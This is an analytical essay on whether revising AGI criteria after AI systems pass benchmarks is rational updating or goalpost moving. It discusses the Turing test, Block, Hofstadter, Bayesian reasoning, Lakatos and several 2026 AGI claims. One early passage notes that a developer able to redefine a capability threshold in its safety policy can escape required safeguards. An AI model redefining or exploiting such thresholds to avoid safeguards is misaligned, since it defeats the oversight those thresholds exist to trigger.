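# Revising the criteria for AGI after benchmarks fall: rational updating or goalpost moving?

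## AGI, benchmarks and the ways a criterion can change

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with broad, flexible ability at about human level. Researchers proposed tests for something like it well before the term existed, and AI systems have now passed many of them. When a system passes, some people conclude that it has the ability the test was meant to measure, but many others conclude that the test was poor and ask for a harder one. Critics accuse this second group of moving the goalposts, and the group responds that it has learned how well the test measures the ability. Either description can be right, and it is hard to tell which one fits a given case.

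The leading AI developers publish frontier safety policies that set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of AI ability that require stronger safeguards. A developer that can redefine a threshold once a model reaches it can escape that requirement. Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that whoever sets the working definition of "AGI" can move company valuations and trigger or delay regulation.

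### Criteria, benchmarks and proxy tests

A criterion is a stated condition that a system must meet to count as AGI, or as having some narrower capability. Researchers do not agree on a single criterion for AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and the company's contract with Microsoft has terms that depend on a declaration of AGI. Expert surveys often ask instead about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that could do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this among the common definitions. A group of 33 authors borrowed a theory from human intelligence testing and asked whether a system matches the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult. The AI researcher François Chollet rejects performance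 as the measure and defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills.

These definitions measure different quantities, so more data about a system will not necessarily make them agree. Using sources from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones checked whether several families of definition supported the strong claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supported it. The definitions based on human intelligence testing and on learning efficiency did not, and the economic one was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing labour. One person did all the scoring, and the evidence is old by the standards of the field. A much stronger system might also satisfy every definition, which would make the choice among them matter less.

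A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert-level questions. Once the best systems score near the maximum, a benchmark is "saturated" and can no longer tell them apart. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that many existing benchmarks are saturating fast. A benchmark becomes a criterion only when someone specifies that a certain score on it counts as AGI, and benchmark developers often decline to do so. ARC Prize, the organisation behind a series of puzzle benchmarks called ARC-AGI, cautions that even saturation of its third version would not prove AGI.

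Nobody can observe general intelligence directly, so every test of it is a proxy, a measurable task that stands in for the capability itself. Benchmarks mostly reward competence on well-specified tasks, in what *Pathways to AGI* (2026) calls "closed worlds". The paper treats good scores as probably necessary for a claim of AGI but not sufficient.

### Tests that define a trait and tests that give evidence of it

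Ludwig Wittgenstein explained the difference between a criterion and a symptom with a medical example. Suppose doctors define angina as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus. Finding the bacillus then settles the diagnosis by definition. An inflamed throat is only a symptom. Doctors have learned from experience that it tends to accompany angina, but a patient can have an inflamed throat without the disease.

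In the Turing test, the best-known test of machine intelligence, an interrogator exchanges text with a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* distinguishes four accounts of what a pass would establish. On the strictest, passing is logically necessary and sufficient for intelligence. On the second, passing is logically sufficient but not necessary, so an intelligent being might fail. On the third, a pass justifies concluding that the machine is intelligent, given other things we know about the world. On the fourth, a pass makes it more probable that the machine is intelligent.

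The philosopher Ned Block made a well-known objection to the stronger accounts. He imagined a machine that passes the test by looking up a stored reply for every possible turn of a conversation. If such a machine is possible and is not intelligent, then intelligence cannot consist in passing the test. The objection is much weaker against the fourth account, because no one could build the table of replies. According to one estimate cited in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a table for fifty exchanges would not fit in the observable universe. Passing may still be very good evidence of intelligence if an unintelligent machine could pass only in a thought experiment. According to the same encyclopedia, Turing himself said that he did not want to define thinking, and he allowed that an intelligent machine might do badly at his game.

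Whether someone has moved the goalposts depends partly on whether they offered the test as a definition or as evidence. Someone who defined a trait by a test changes the definition if they then deny the trait to a machine that passes. But a person who offered the test only as evidence can consistently doubt that the machine has the trait if something outweighs the pass, such as the discovery that a hidden person was operating the machine. Much of the quarrel seems to come from people who never said which they meant.

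### The AI effect

Decades before anyone argued about AGI, observers noticed that people tended to discount machines' successes. In his *CV*, the computer scientist Larry Tesler dates his remark that "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet" to about 1970. He explained that many people define humanity partly by an intelligence they believe only humans have, so they conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do is not intelligence. Others later named this habit the "AI effect".

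Most people quote Tesler as saying that *artificial* intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet, a version that Douglas Hofstadter printed in 1979. The misquotation changes his claim about what people count as intelligence into one about what they count as part of a research field. A field can drop a solved problem from its agenda without anyone denying that the solution is intelligent. The misquoted version is closer to a 1971 remark that O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, traces to Bertram Raphael, who described AI as a collective name for problems that nobody yet knew how to solve properly by computer.

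Pamela McCorduck gave the classic description of the AI effect in *Machines Who Think*, her 1979 history of the field. Each time somebody got a computer to do something new, she wrote, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, sees this as reversing the usual order of proof, since critics name the missing ingredient only after the machine has succeeded. He contrasts this with the opposite mistake, the "ELIZA effect", named after a simple 1966 chatbot whose users credited it with feelings and self-awareness.

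Chess is the standard example. People had long treated strong play as a proxy for thinking. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, chess "suddenly became less important in the intelligence discussion", Deni Ellis Béchard writes in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. The article also cites Hofstadter's view that people redraw the borders of "real intelligence" in such cases. Critics replied that Deep Blue had won by brute-force search. That reply could be an excuse, but it could equally reflect a discovery that a machine can play chess supremely well without the flexible ability people had assumed it required.

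Neither Tesler nor McCorduck counted cases, so their remarks show that the habit exists but not how common it is. The timing of a revision does not by itself prove that critics are moving the goalposts, because a test's flaw often becomes clear only when something passes it. McCorduck later wrote that the central issue was the "social, not scientific, definition" of thinking, which suggests that she did not expect better tests to end the argument.

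### Five changes that people call goalpost moving

Suppose someone once said, "A program that beats the world chess champion is intelligent," and a program then does it or comes close. At least five things can then happen to the criterion.

| Change | What moves | What stays | In the chess case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying the wording | A detail left open | The trait, the test and the level | "Beats" means winning a six-game match at tournament speed |
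| Replacing a broken test | The test | The trait and the level | A grandmaster was secretly supplying moves, so the organisers hold a supervised match |
| Raising the bar | The level, upwards | The trait | The program must win every game |
| Lowering the bar | The level, downwards | The trait | Beating a strong club player is enough |
| Changing the concept | The trait | Perhaps only the word | Intelligence means learning an unfamiliar game quickly |

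Goalpost moving, as a fault, means changing a criterion because a system met it, without independent reason to think the criterion was wrong. Lowering a criterion because a system failed it is the same fault. People can make any of the five changes for good or bad reasons, and in practice the kinds of change overlap.

Clarifying a criterion can decide whether a system meets it, even though clarification seems the least objectionable kind of change. Turing did not specify how long his game should last, how many rounds to play or how to score it. Some commentators take the pass mark from his prediction that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of a correct identification after five minutes. Others require the machine to convince the interrogator more often than chance would. This left room for Béchard to write in Scientific American that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 "decisively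 passed" in 2025, while the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, whose list of claimants ends with GPT-4, maintains that no reported test had kept to Turing's terms. Newer benchmarks leave similar gaps. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software around a model that controls what it can see, remember and do during a test. With an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9%. Anyone who had set "90% on ARC-AGI-3" as a criterion without specifying the harness could now conclude either that the model had met it or that it had not.

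*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report, describes a new form of overfitting on the earlier ARC-AGI puzzles, in which models do well partly because they have adapted to the puzzles' format. The size of this effect could not be measured, but the report concludes that the design had to change. If the scores did overstate the ability, a new test of the same ability corrects the measurement. The report also makes replacement part of its criterion, under which AGI will have arrived when people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. On that view, a new benchmark after each defeat leaves the criterion unchanged. But no single pass can establish AGI, and the criterion does not specify how hard people must search for a remaining gap before they stop.

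The bar for AGI can rise in skill or in breadth, which are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google considers the first large language models general, although they could barely put a sentence together. He complains that many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, an ability far above the human level, which raises the bar, or something like consciousness, which changes the concept.

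Other critics complain that the criteria for AGI are being lowered. The science writer Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, says that the field used to redraw the line between human and machine after every advance to keep the two apart, but that the leading AI companies are now trying to erase it. The sceptics Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". The AGI Society found that neither statement specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Because neither man had said what criteria he was using, it is hard to prove that either lowered them, and there is little in their claims that anyone could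 check.

A change in the concept of AGI can change whether a system qualifies, even when every fact about the system stays the same. Astronomers reclassified Pluto in this way when they redefined "planet" in 2006. The blog post *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024) treats that episode as an exception, because the meanings of words usually follow common usage and can't be decreed by an authority. No organization has the authority to define "AGI" as astronomers defined "planet", so people can switch between the economic definition and the learning-efficiency one without saying so, and often without noticing.

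### Prior, likelihood ratio and posterior

Bayesian reasoning, the standard mathematical account of how evidence should change belief, offers a way to measure how much evidence passing a test provides. The *prior* is how probable a hypothesis seems before the result. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the result is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior, written as odds, by the likelihood ratio gives the *posterior*, the odds after the result.

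Suppose an observer gives a system a 20% chance of having general ability, or odds of 1 to 4. The observer expects a system with that ability to pass a certain test 90% of the time, and one without it to pass 30% of the time. The system then passes the test.

> Likelihood ratio: 0.90 ÷ 0.30 = 3
> Posterior odds: 3 × (1 to 4) = 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%

The pass has more than doubled the observer's confidence but left it below one half. A defining test is the extreme case, in which nothing without the trait can pass, so the 30% becomes zero and one pass settles the matter. Repeating an ordinary test can bring it closer to that. Three independent passes would multiply the odds by 27 and raise the observer's confidence to about 87%, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives so much more weight to many long games against skilled interrogators than to a single short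 one. Repetition removes luck but doesn't correct a persistent flaw in the test, so a system that has seen the answers will still pass every time.

In these terms, calling a test poor after a system passes it means saying that 30% was too low an estimate of how often systems without general ability would pass. If they would pass 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.1 and the observer ends at 22%, close to the starting probability. The critic then needs a reason for the higher figure other than reluctance to believe that the system has general ability.

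## The case that raising the bar is evasion

Some researchers and philosophers think that most critics have no such reason. In their view, the old tests were reasonable, machines have passed enough of them, and the call for harder ones puts off an unwelcome conclusion. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), four academics at the University of California San Diego, made the best-known recent case for this view in the *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They concluded that the large language models (LLMs) of early 2026, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, did have it. Philosophers replied at length on the blogs Daily Nous (*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*) and Leiter Reports (*Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*), and many of them were unconvinced.

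### The argument from accumulated evidence

Chen and his co-authors start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They require both breadth (ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in each). They set no exact threshold because they think any would be arbitrary. People can still recognise clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it however well they calculate.

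Much of their case consists of rejecting proposed requirements for general intelligence. Erika Johnson, who described the commentary for the university, explains that they do not ask for perfection or mastery of every field, since no human has either. They also do not ask for a humanlike mind or superintelligence. They reject the claim that general intelligence needs a body, because Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They answer the objection that LLMs act only when prompted by pointing out that the Oracle of Delphi also responded only when asked. Nor do they think it matters that LLMs need far more data than a child does, since a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year.

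Chen and his co-authors then sort the evidence into three tiers. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, and GPT-4.5's result in 2025 is some evidence of both. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make. They hold that the best LLMs have reached the first two tiers, and that general intelligence does not require the third.

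AI has since moved towards that third tier. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said an internal model generated the proof and GPT-6 Astra then formalised and verified it. The Society cautions against crediting one system with abilities spread across several, which matters when judging whether a particular model is AGI.

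Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Humans have general intelligence.
2. We attribute it to other people by inference from what they say and do. No single test settles the matter, but evidence accumulates.
3. We should judge machines by the same standard, and not ask of them what we do not ask of individual people.
4. LLMs have supplied the first two tiers of evidence, which is more than we have for most people we consider intelligent.
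5. General intelligence is the best explanation of that evidence. The rival explanation, that LLMs only recombine patterns from their training data, keeps forecasting failures that do not happen.
6. So LLMs have general intelligence, and a critic who meets every pass with a harder test is resisting the evidence.

Step 5 is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would, if true, best account for the evidence. This step also contains the charge of evasion. Chen and colleagues write that hypotheses which "retreat before each new success" amount to "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

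### Earlier and later declarations of AGI

Other writers had drawn the same conclusion from much weaker systems. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared that year's LLMs to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although every later one outclasses it. Their criterion was competence at tasks the model had not been trained to do. They thought most commentators refused to call these models AGI because they distrusted the tests, favoured a rival theory of intelligence, wanted to keep something special for humans, or feared the economic consequences. They considered distrust of the tests healthy, but not the other reasons.

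Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also offer a rule for separating fair criticism from unfair. An "empirical" critic predicts that a certain method will not work, and is proved wrong when a system built that way passes a well-constructed test. A "prescriptive" critic says that a system must both pass the test and work in the approved way. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig answer that passing the test should be enough and that, if it isn't, people should amend the test. They therefore accept new tests, but object when critics keep the same test and add a condition about how the system works. They admit that developers had tuned models to the questions in law and medical exams, and that the models could pass without being fit to practise.

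The people who declared in 2026 that AGI had been reached used criteria with so little in common that a critic could reject every declaration while holding to one criterion. In January, Willison (2026) reposted the writer Robin Sloan's announcement that "AGI is here!" Sloan based this on generality of purpose, arguing that developers had trained every earlier AI for a particular job. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital's *2026* applies the phrase "functionally AGI" to agents that can work on long tasks. Kahn (2026) reports that Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, made his claim on a podcast in March. Huang's test then was the ability to create a $1 billion company, but Roytburg (2026) points out that he did not mention it when he repeated the claim in September.

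The advisory firm Forrester has a better record, because it published its criterion in August 2025, before the result. It defined AGI as software that acts autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* concludes that GPT-6 Astra has reached the lowest of the firm's four stages. But Forrester made that stage easy to reach, even though it published its criterion early. The stage requires effective action only within a specific domain and under close supervision, which falls well short of the definition. The report also gives Astra credit for learning, although Astra loses what it learned when each session ends.

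### Do machines face a harder standard than people?

Chen and his co-authors complain that "we credit individual people with general intelligence on the basis of much weaker evidence". This is true, and it looks like a double standard, but the philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, argues that it isn't one. A shopper can tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a plant, but a glance is no longer enough once the shopper learns that many people have been making convincing fakes. Similarly, we know that a human speaker has a brain like ours and that a team of engineers built the LLM. Maudlin considers it proper reasoning, not bias, to take that into account.

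The Bayesian terms introduced earlier make his point more exact. Suppose an observer is 99% sure, before any test, that an adult stranger has general intelligence. A pass with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds from 99:1 to 297:1. In the earlier example, a pass with the same ratio raised the machine's probability from 20% to only 43%. The observer gives both passes equal weight but ends up sure of the person and undecided about the machine. The weights may also differ, since a machine can reach a good answer in ways an unaided person can't, such as by training on a million similar questions.

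More evidence can close the gap, since six independent passes of that strength would take the machine from 20% to over 99%. The breadth of the evidence therefore matters so much to Chen's argument because a flaw in olympiad problems is unlikely to be a flaw in tests of conversation or practical reasoning too. But if training on most of the world's published text inflates every score, the passes are not independent and are much weaker evidence.

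Maudlin would not accept even that. When another commenter asked whether performance alone could ever persuade him, he said no, because Block's imaginary table of stored replies would perform just as well. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) rejects the idea of weighing explanations at all. He argues that nobody treats it as an open question whether the stage magicians Penn and Teller do real magic, because their methods can only imitate it, and he thinks computers can likewise only imitate intelligence. Neither man is moving a goalpost, since neither offered a test that a machine could pass by its behaviour. But readers of Feser's blog asked whether his argument rules out anything that a computer might one day do. If it doesn't, no benchmark result can count for or against it.

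### Lakatos on retreating theories

The charge of dogmatic retreat has a precedent in the philosophy of science. In the 1970s Imre Lakatos argued that scientists work within research programmes, each with a hard core of claims that its followers refuse to give up and auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. Lakatos did not think adjustment was a fault. He called a programme *progressive* if its adjustments lead to new predictions and some of those come true, and *degenerating* if the adjustments only catch up with known facts or the new predictions keep failing.

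The same move has both succeeded and failed in astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune where they had calculated it would be. They also proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury strayed from its predicted path, but they never found it.

For a sceptic about LLMs, the hard core is the claim that LLMs lack general intelligence, and the adjustable part is the list of tasks that require it. One commenter on Leiter Reports holds that LLMs can only interpolate, meaning that they fill gaps between their training examples but cannot go beyond them. But the commenter grants that most of what humans do, including in science, is interpolation. Almost any success is then compatible with the theory. Another commenter objects that with data as complex as an LLM's, practically every new input goes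 beyond the examples, so it is hard to say what would count as evidence against the theory. A sceptic who defends the core this way explains each passed test afterwards and predicts nothing new, which is how Lakatos describes a degenerating research programme.

Chen describes a different kind of sceptic, one "always predicting failure just beyond current achievements". This sceptic makes new predictions, and the complaint is that they turn out false, though some may yet hold. A critic in the same thread cites the statistician Gary Smith, who asked LLMs to draw a possum with its body parts labelled. The models drew the animal well but placed the labels more or less at random, which the critic attributes to a lack of experience outside text. A reply calls this an engineering problem and expects models to pass within one to three years. Both sides have made claims that could prove wrong, which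 Lakatos would have approved of.

Lakatos's account supports the word "degenerating" better than "dogmatic". He thought a scientist could reasonably stay with a degenerating programme, hoping it would recover, provided the scientist admitted its poor record. He also judged programmes against their rivals, so the claim that LLMs have general intelligence needs successful predictions of its own, and it has some. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expected new tests to fall quickly, and advised critics to wait a few weeks before calling AI hype. According to Forrester, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from about 1% to 62.7%, achieved by Astra, in six months. But someone who believes developers are adding one narrow skill after another would also expect benchmarks to fall. A pass favours general intelligence over that view only to the extent that the task was unlike anything in training.

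### Has anyone actually moved?

Showing that a critic is being evasive requires showing that the same person set a criterion, saw a machine meet it and then rejected it. Such people are harder to find than accusers suggest. Turing died in 1954, and today's critics of his test did not devise it. ARC Prize created ARC-AGI-3, and its staff declined to treat Astra's score on it as AGI. The Next Web (2026) reports that ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop did not think there was enough evidence yet. But ARC Prize had never offered the benchmark as a criterion for AGI.

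Forrester's analysts accuse the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus of helping to write a definition of AGI based on a well-educated adult and then shifting to ten much harder tasks from a bet. But Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage published the ten tasks at the end of 2024, before the definition appeared in October 2025. Marcus cited the same ten when he answered Huang in September 2026. The analysts have a stronger case when they say that the bar is too high. One of the tasks is to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which hardly any well-educated adult could do. That makes it a poor criterion for human-level ability, but it was just as poor when Marcus and Brundage proposed it.

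Chen and his co-authors, who accuse others of moving the goalposts, face a similar charge. Daniel Story, writing on Daily Nous, observes that they define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, then dismiss the requirement to perform physical tasks as human-centred bias. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse them of weakening the historical meaning of AGI.

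The bar can also rise without anyone raising it. Suppose 100 critics each commit to a single test: 25 choose chess, 25 conversation, 25 professional exams and 25 original research. Machines pass the tests in that order, and critics concede and stop writing when their test is passed. After chess, the 75 still writing all want something harder. After the exams, only the 25 who chose original research are left. A reader who treats "the critics" as one group will think they changed their criterion three times, although no individual did.

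The two blog threads look much like this. Will Conner asks for a system that forms new goals and adapts as it pursues them. Others ask for experience of the physical world, or doubt that an LLM is a single thing that could be intelligent at all. On a third blog, *Turing cycles* (2026) questions the term itself, arguing that people adopted "AGI" to mean something beyond ordinary AI and that human-level intelligence is a mix of different abilities. Nothing in these replies suggests that their writers once accepted the Turing test or a set of exams. A few demands do seem ad hoc. One commenter proposes comparing a machine only with a human who uses the same energy and space, a condition that would have looked odd in any definition of intelligence before machines began to do well.

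If different critics are dropping out in turn, their number should shrink each time a machine passes a test, and some of them should say they have changed their minds. If critics are evading the evidence, the same people should keep proposing new tests. Telling which is happening requires dated statements from the same people before and after a machine passes, which a single thread or a one-time survey can't provide. Without those statements, Chen and his co-authors can fairly accuse particular sceptics of retreating, but not sceptics in general, because some may have set a demanding criterion years ago and still be waiting for a machine to meet it.

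## The case that a passed test can prove to have been a poor one

A critic who accepts a test and later rejects it may have learned something from the system that passed. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who printed the popular version of Tesler's remark, is one of the few critics who left dated statements from before and after a machine passed the test. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, his 1979 book about minds and machines, he guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. Programs that could "will be programs of general intelligence", he wrote, and one of them might refuse a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. He presented this as a personal opinion that might change as AI developed.

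### Hofstadter on chess

Hofstadter based his guess on a theory about how experts play chess, according to an account by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted in a comment on the LessWrong post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*. Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess champion, had told Hofstadter that experts choose moves by recognising patterns on the board. The programs of the mid-1970s searched ahead through possible moves instead, and played like good amateurs. Hearst argued that no program would match the best humans unless it perceived the board as experts do, and Hofstadter believed him.

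Faster computers proved both men wrong. In February 1996, Deep Blue beat Kasparov in the first game of a match, though Kasparov won the match. Hofstadter told the New York Times, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," in a story The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He compared Deep Blue's method to flying without flapping wings. According to Mitchell, he said at a 2014 meeting at Google that he had been "dead wrong".

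Hofstadter had better evidence against chess as a test than a machine's victory alone, which distinguishes this case from the AI effect. His guess implied that a program able to beat everyone at chess would be able to do much else. The computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Deep Blue could not learn, answer "What is checkmate?" or say whether a bishop on a black square would ever reach a white one. A system that plays superb chess and can do nothing else is a counterexample to the claim that superb chess requires general intelligence.

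Davis's next defence of Hofstadter is harder to accept. He thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won the match by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak. But he added that the essential point would stand even if a later program overcame this human ability too, as the next version of Deep Blue did in 1997. Davis therefore counted Kasparov's win as evidence for the theory but ruled out in advance counting a loss as evidence against it.

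Hofstadter turned to music and literature, which according to The Spokesman-Review he thought "require a soul". Nobody can test for a soul, but music was not a new demand, since he had also speculated about it in 1979. When a program called EMI wrote a mazurka that many faculty members at a leading music school took for real Chopin, he said he was terrified, and he did not downgrade music as he had chess. In 2023 he also changed his mind about language models. He had long held that intelligence means finding the essence of a situation, mostly by analogy, and once ChatGPT seemed to do this, he asked how anyone could say that it wasn't thinking. So he gave up chess as a test for a good reason, and later conceded on a criterion he had held all along.

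### Why a pass does not prove the ability

Psychologists say a test has construct validity to the extent that it measures the trait it is supposed to measure. They cannot observe the trait directly, so they check whether scores relate to other measures as the trait should. For instance, scores on a reasoning test should correlate with scores on other reasoning tests and depend little on handwriting.

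A test can be valid for one group and not for another. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, gives the example of vocabulary, which is a fair sign of intelligence among children who grew up with the same language. It would be absurd to judge the intelligence of a child raised in Spanish by an English vocabulary test. The validity of human intelligence tests depends on facts about people, such as the fact that people who know many words also tend to reason well. Roitblat argues that such relationships no longer hold in a machine after training. He cites a College Board figure that 20 hours of practice is associated with a 115-point gain on the SAT, an American university admissions test, and notes that language models train on far more practice material than a student could memorise in that time.

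Roitblat also accuses people who infer general intelligence from a pass of a logical fallacy called affirming the consequent:

> If a system has general intelligence, it will pass the test.
> The system passed the test.
> Therefore, the system has general intelligence.

Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, because something else may also lead to a pass. Roitblat illustrates this with a puzzle about a chequerboard of 64 squares with two opposite corners, which are always the same colour, cut off. The solver must say whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover the remaining 62. One solver might try every arrangement and find that none works. Another might notice that each domino covers one square of each colour, while the board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Both correctly answer no, but the first has to start again for a board of a different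 size, whereas the second can answer at once.

The charge of fallacy refutes anyone who treats a pass as proof, but it is much weaker against someone who treats a pass as evidence. A doctor who infers influenza from a fever and a cough during an epidemic reasons the same way, and is often right because few other things cause those symptoms at such a time. Roitblat goes further and says that it is impossible to infer the method from the success. His own puzzle suggests otherwise, since a larger board would soon distinguish the two solvers. A critic therefore has to show that a system could quite easily have passed without general intelligence, and it helps to name a further test that would reveal the lack.

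### The Turing test and Block's objections

Critics of the Turing test had made much of this case decades before a language model passed it. Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* contains two objections. The better known concerns a machine that looks up stored replies and, in Block's words, "has the intelligence of a toaster". Its programmers might write the replies by imagining what one of their aunts would say, so all the wit in the conversation would come from the programmers.

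Block's other objection is to relying on human judges. ELIZA, the 1966 chatbot, looked for key words such as "father" and gave a stock response, yet its inventor's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block thought a more complex but equally unintelligent program might fool almost anyone. How often people are fooled depends on how suspicious they are and how much they know about computers, and he thought it silly to tie the nature of intelligence to such things.

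Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego published the main modern result in 2025. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose which one was human, according to PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. Judges who could not tell the two apart would pick the machine about half the time, so GPT-4.5 seemed more human than the people it was paired with.

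Both models were told to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without this persona, their rates fell sharply, to below 40%. Jones and Bergen also tested ELIZA, which judges took for the human 23% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona, which they took for the human 21% of the time. A valid test of intelligence should have scored GPT-4o, which could write working software, far above ELIZA, which could only rearrange a user's sentences. Judges seem to have responded largely to style. In 2014, the chatbot Eugene Goostman had exploited the same weakness by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its mistakes.

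A sceptic who rejects the Turing test after these results can therefore cite Block's objection, which predates them, and data from the study itself. Neither is ad hoc. Some people no doubt first took an interest in Block in 2025, when his argument became useful to them, but their motives do not weaken it.

Of the two objections, only the one about gullible judges counts against GPT-4.5's 2025 result. The lookup machine counts against using the test to define intelligence, but it does not show that GPT-4.5 lacks intelligence, because GPT-4.5 is not a lookup table and answers questions that nobody wrote down in advance. Block himself allowed that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, however much its designers had contributed.

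Block also anticipated the complaint that he was moving the goalposts. The objection was that people normally judge intelligence by what a system does, so adding a condition about its insides gives the word a new meaning. He replied with the example of a man who plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once, but is found to be copying each one's moves against the other. People who then stop calling him a genius have not changed the meaning of the word. Block argued that our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows that a performance can mislead when it merely echoes someone else's intelligence. He claimed only that some ways of producing the behaviour, such as the lookup table, do not count as intelligent. He did not require machines to work as people do, and he thought it would be chauvinism to call friendly Martians unintelligent because they processed information quite differently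 from us.

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami disputes this, arguing in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If he is right, critics can replace a poor test with a better test of behaviour and do not need to look inside the system.

### The reply to the *Nature* article

Quattrociocchi and colleagues use both kinds of argument against Chen and his co-authors. Capraro's own summary, repeated in New Savanna's *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), is that people who declare AGI have swapped a definition based on robustness, generalisation and reliability for one based on benchmarks, confuse benchmark scores with the ability to handle something new, and ignore that the same output can come from quite different processes.

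For the last point, the reply cites a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even among photographs they had never seen. Few would conclude that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. The reply also describes a 2025 study in which language models often reached the same verdicts about news sources as human evaluators. But when evidence was thin, the humans tended to withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers.

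The historical complaint reverses the usual accusation, since it charges the optimists with moving the goalposts closer. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors hold that the meaning of AGI stayed broadly stable for years after Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published a formal definition of machine intelligence in 2007. Legg and Hutter defined it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed this as a sum:

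> Intelligence of agent π = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every computable environment μ

V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. Nobody can compute the sum exactly, because no general method exists for finding K.

The formula supports part of the complaint, because it requires a system to do well across an unlimited variety of situations, and a fixed set of exam questions covers very few of them. It doesn't support the objection about different processes, because it has no term for how the agent works. Block's lookup-table machine would score well on it if the table were large enough. The formula also doesn't set the level at which a system becomes AGI, which makes it hard to say that anyone has lowered that level.

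The claim of stability is also too strong. In the earliest known use of the term, in 1997, the physicist Mark Gubrud wrote of systems usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. His description is close to the economic definitions that the reply treats as a later weakening. Breadth and flexibility do go back to the beginning, and it is fair to ask Chen and his co-authors for evidence of them, but they were not the only things people meant by AGI.

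### Which of the claimed limits remain

Quattrociocchi and his co-authors also list things that AI systems could not do in February 2026. These claims matter more than the history, because a measured deficit is a good reason to distrust a passed test. Some of the claims stayed true for only a few months.

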